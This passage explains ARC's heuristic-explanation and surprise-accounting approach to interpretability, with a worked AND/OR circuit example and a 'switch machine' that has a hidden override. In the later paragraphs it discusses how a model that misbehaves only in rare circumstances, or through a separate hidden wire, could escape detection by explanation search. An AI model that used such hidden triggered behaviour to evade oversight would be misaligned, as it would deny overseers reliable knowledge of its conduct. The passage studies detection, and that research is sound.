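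A mathematical proof would be the safest kind of explanation. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* starts from an experiment by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who proved lower bounds on a small network's accuracy. Checking every possible input gave the best bound but made the proof very long. At the other extreme, one line is enough to prove that the network is at least 0% accurate. Proofs that used more of the network's structure fell in between, and could establish a given accuracy in fewer steps.

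ARC thinks that proofs won't work for large networks. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, using the worst case for each. Proving that something has no pattern is also very hard. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although this is the obvious guess if we know of no pattern in them.

A heuristic explanation is a guess of this kind. Researchers assume that a system has no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and they revise the explanation if they find more. They already reason this way about the curve detectors in InceptionV1 when they assume that no unnoticed neuron cancels the signal from an early detector to a later one. For the small network in the proofs, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved minimums were.

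In the switch machine, such a guess can be better than testing. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 switches are up at random, and the override works only when twenty particular switches are all up. Someone who knew this and treated the switches as independent would estimate the chance of an override at 0.3²⁰, or about one in 29 billion. The exact figure is about one in 45 billion. A million trials would almost certainly show no override. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* describes ARC's current goal as making predictions that are certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from samples.

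#### Surprise accounting

To compare explanations, ARC asks how surprising the behaviour still is once we have the explanation. An event with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so it is one bit for a fair coin to land heads. An explanation also has to pay for every pattern it mentions:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that always outputs TRUE. Its eight inputs feed two halves of the circuit, and a final gate combines the results. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of input values.

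| What the explanation mentions | Cost of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so once we know the final gate is an OR, each output has a surprise of only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern that makes the halves tend to disagree. This raises the chance of TRUE to about 78%, but describing the pattern takes another 15 bits.

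Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Since "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", the second half always outputs the opposite of the first. One half therefore always outputs TRUE, so the final OR gate does too.

The pattern of NOT gates improved the total by less than a tenth of a bit, yet the complete explanation depends on it. This supports the critics of proxy tasks, because a researcher who dropped every idea that barely improved the score would have stopped one step before finding that explanation.

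The number of bits needed to state a pattern depends partly on what we treat as the alternatives. Saying that the final gate is an OR takes one bit because ARC assumes that every gate is either an AND or an OR. With four kinds of gate, it would take two bits. ARC's researchers acknowledge that they have no settled way to choose the alternatives. Franklin-Hall's problem about which variables to allow therefore returns as a problem about how many bits to assign to each pattern.

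Surprise accounting also allows explanations that no person could take in. If a network has memorised facts, ARC accepts a table of those facts as an explanation when no other has a lower total surprise. The coin-toss table of 2²⁰ entries almost certainly has no explanation much better than the table itself. Critics may be right that such a network has no short explanation, but on ARC's account it still has an explanation.

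#### Understanding or a substitute for it

ARC hopes to automate the search. A program would start with a general explanation containing many adjustable numbers, then adjust them to reduce the total surprise, much as training reduces a network's error. It would do this while the network was training, to take account of how the network came to behave as it does. The explanation could then help detect inputs that the network handles unusually.

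Critics doubt that this search would find the behaviour people most worry about. If a model misbehaves only in very rare circumstances, explaining that behaviour hardly reduces the total surprise on ordinary inputs, so there is little reason for the program to include it. ARC hopes that a good explanation of ordinary behaviour will also cover rare cases. For instance, the 23-bit explanation is probably still the best one for someone who knows only that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, and it implies that the circuit outputs TRUE on all of them.

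That works for the circuit because the same structure produces every output. In the switch machine, a separate wire can produce the override, so even a perfect explanation of how the count rings the bell doesn't reveal the override.

If the search succeeded, people could predict a network's behaviour without understanding it. An explanation with millions of adjustable numbers would be too large for anyone to reason with in the way Beisbart's account of understanding requires. The program could still do more than an oracle that only gives answers, since its explanation would identify structure in the network that the behaviour depends on. In some cases, it might also find a short explanation, like the one for the circuit, that a person could learn.

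ARC's proposal is therefore a substitute for understanding, and as a plan for large networks it comes closest to rejecting the relevant-features view. It still requires an explanation to show what a behaviour depends on, but it doesn't require that a person be able to reason with the explanation. People would rely on the explanation much as mathematicians trust a computer's check of the four-colour theorem without knowing why four colours are enough. The mathematicians have a stronger guarantee, though, because a heuristic explanation can be wrong if the search has missed something.
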